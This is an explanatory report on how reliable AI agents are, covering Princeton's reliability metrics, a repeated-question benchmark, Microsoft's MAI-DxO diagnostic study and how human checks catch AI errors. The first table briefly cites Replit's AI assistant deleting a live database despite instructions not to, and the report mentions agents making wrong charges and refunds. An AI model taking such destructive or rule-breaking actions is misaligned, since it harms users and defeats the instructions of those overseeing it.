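Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, borrow ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divide it into four parts, and the first three of their examples below are hypothetical:

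| | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, on repeated runs | It approves a refund on three of five identical requests |
| Robustness | It copes with new wording, changed data formats and broken tools | It books the right flight for "Friday morning" but not for "Friday AM" |
| Predictability | Its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | It is 90% confident in its warnings, but only 55% are correct |
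| Safety | It rarely breaks rules, and does little damage when it does | Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to |

They use twelve measures in all. One of them, outcome consistency, is based on how often an agent succeeds at a task over several runs. If p is that success rate, the score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents are both right 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other succeeds on three of every five attempts at every task, so it scores 0.04. An employer can give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but can't predict whether the second will succeed on any given attempt.

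Predictability matters for a similar reason. If an agent fails on a fifth of its tasks but is less confident about the ones it fails, a person can check the doubtful ones and accept the rest. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues paired each success with every failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the agent had been more confident about the success. An agent whose confidence was unrelated to whether it succeeded would score 0.5.

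### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

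Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on GAIA. In the latest results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares three of the 15 agents:

| | Most reliable agent | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
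| Accuracy | 74.6% | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Greater confidence in successes than failures | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Coping with broken tools | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coping with reworded instructions | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The most accurate agent fails on one task in five, and its confidence distinguishes failures from successes only slightly better than chance. An employer who wanted to catch its failures would therefore have to check nearly everything.

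All three agents handle broken tools perfectly, probably because a broken tool usually produces an error message and the agent can then try again. An agent gets no such message when it misreads a refund policy. In the customer service tasks, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds.

The slow progress partly reflects how the researchers measured it. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts at every task has an outcome consistency of 0.36, and so does one that succeeds on 80%. An agent that improved from 20% to 80% would be far more useful, but its consistency score wouldn't change. The least accurate agent is more consistent than ten of the others, mostly because it fails so regularly. Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from accuracy on purpose, which helps to diagnose what is wrong with an agent, but an employer deciding whether to use one should look at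 both.

The measurements have also needed corrections. Outside readers noticed that an earlier formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The tracker now uses a corrected formula, and the general trend remains. Earlier research found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so only 26 remain. With the faulty tasks removed, the agents' confidence looked better calibrated, because the answer key no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

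### Asking an easy question sixteen times

The newest models are better at repeating a success, at least on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. A model tries each variant four times and passes the set only if all 16 answers are correct.

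The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the sets on average. These are the results for some leading models:

| | Right on a single try | Sets with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

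The share of failed sets fell by more than half from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and by almost half from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. This is much faster progress than in the Princeton study. But the Princeton agents had to carry out multi-step tasks, while these models answered single questions. A model can also pass more sets just by becoming more accurate.

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are on questions it gets wrong every time, so running it again doesn't help. It answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times. If its errors were scattered at random, it would pass only about 70% of the sets (0.978¹⁶). Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from answers that varied between runs.

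About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and many were near misses, such as a count off by one. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Longer reasoning raised the pass rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on sets in maths and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on picture sets.

The benchmark doesn't show how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

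People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people answered one question from each set, using at most pen and paper or a plain notepad, and 90.8% of their individual answers were right. That figure overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 right answers in a row. If their errors were independent of one another, they would do so about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶).

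But people and models tend to fail on different questions. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and maths, while models showed the opposite pattern. The models often failed on the same questions as each other. In one set of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. When an AI reads pictures, a person may therefore check its work better than a second AI from another company would.

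### Diagnosing very hard medical cases

In October 2026, the journal Science published a Microsoft study in which AI did much better than doctors at diagnosis, where errors are costly. The AI, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of cases from US emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

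*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The doctor or AI first saw a summary of two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils. They could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file revealed only the information they asked for.

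Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one. It accepted answers with small omissions as long as the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's own doctors graded a sample of the diagnoses and mostly agreed with this model. Where they disagreed, the model had usually been too strict.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the others' work for mistakes. In the earlier version of the study, this arrangement greatly reduced the cost of tests but improved accuracy only slightly. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% alone, with tests costing $7,850 per case, and 79.9% as the panel, with tests costing $2,397 per case.

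### What the simulation leaves out

The doctors in the comparison were general practitioners and internists. TechCrunch, which 박 cites, points out that hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The doctors' score also rose by 14 percentage points when they could look things up, so the size of the AI's lead depends heavily on their working conditions. The comparison didn't include a team of specialists, which might have done considerably better than 36%.

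The simulated patients were also easier than real ones. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, a sample may get contaminated, and someone may become dangerously ill while waiting for a result. When a doctor or the AI ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the model answering from the case record made up a plausible result. Nori and colleagues designed it this way because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Doctors reviewed 508 of the model's responses and flagged only eight as possible problems, but a plausible result may differ from what the real patient's test would have shown.

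Every case also had an illness to find. A family doctor spends much of the day with people who will recover without treatment, and an AI that looks for rare diseases in all of them could cause a lot of needless worry and testing. The 83% figure doesn't measure how often that would happen.

Other research suggests that models can reach the correct final diagnosis despite weak reasoning. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested 21 language models on clinical scenarios. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they often failed to make a good list of possible illnesses to test for. MAI-DxO's five roles address this weakness, but the system still gets about one case in six wrong.

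### How reliable does such work have to be?

In *New Paper*, an essay on the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to get there. But the standard depends on how much the agent does alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be unacceptable on its own but useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its work.

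Forecasts of when AI will reach 99.9% vary widely depending on which trend is extended. In the MIT study of office tasks, failures halve about every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and at that pace cutting them from 10% to 0.1% would take 15 to 19 years. On Humanity's First Exam, one new version of a model halved the failures, and on the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects done acceptably rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Extending the Princeton trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but Rabanser and colleagues reject that forecast because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

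Current benchmarks are too small to show that an agent has reached such a standard. An agent that passed all five runs of each of the 26 customer service tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as 2.3%. Showing 99.9% accuracy with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 audited cases without an error, and showing 99.999% would take about 300,000.

People in high-stakes jobs don't reach 99.9% alone either. In the hospital data from Flynn and colleagues, 1.4% of doses involved a potentially significant medication error, 14 times the rate that a 99.9% standard would allow. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a target no pilot could meet alone. It relies on backup systems, checklists and a second pilot.

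Suppose a worker makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, and two later checks each catch 90% of the mistakes that reach them. An uncorrected mistake would remain in 0.02% of cases. An AI with the same 2% error rate would match that result if the checks caught its mistakes just as often. If each check caught only half of the AI's mistakes that reached it, the final rate would be 0.5%, or 25 times as high.

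An AI may therefore be good enough for work where one error can do serious harm well before it reaches 99.9% reliability on its own, as long as the checks around it remain and catch the kinds of errors it makes. Replacing a person can weaken those checks. For example, a nurse giving a drug may notice that the doctor prescribed the wrong one, but a machine that only dispenses the drug will not. A widely used model can also repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's habitual mistake affects only that doctor's patients. But once somebody finds the model's error, the developer may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

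### Testing AI under supervision

The medical studies so far don't show how many errors remain when doctors supervise AI in ordinary care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients in the emergency department and the hospital. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned.

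Another study in Science came closer to clinical practice. The AI gave second opinions on what might be wrong with patients, but it didn't make decisions in real time or manage anyone's care. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, said the study's press release was too optimistic in saying that AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions.

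A trial of supervised AI should compare the number of errors that remain after a doctor's review with the number doctors make without AI. A hospital could choose at random which doctors supervise an AI agent, as Alibaba did with workers in its customer service experiment, and have independent experts establish the correct diagnoses later.

Comparing the AI alone with the doctor alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 10% of patients and the AI misdiagnoses 8%. A doctor who reviews the AI's diagnoses corrects some of its errors, but also wrongly overrules 3% of its correct ones:

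| | Doctor corrects half of the AI's errors | Doctor corrects a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Errors the doctor adds | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Patients misdiagnosed | 6.8% | 10.0% |

In the first case, supervised AI prevents about a third of the misdiagnoses. In the second, patients are no better off than with a doctor alone, even though the AI is more accurate than the doctor. A detection rate of a tenth is plausible, since Huang and colleagues estimated that the clinician in their chest X-ray data caught only 9% of the AI's errors.
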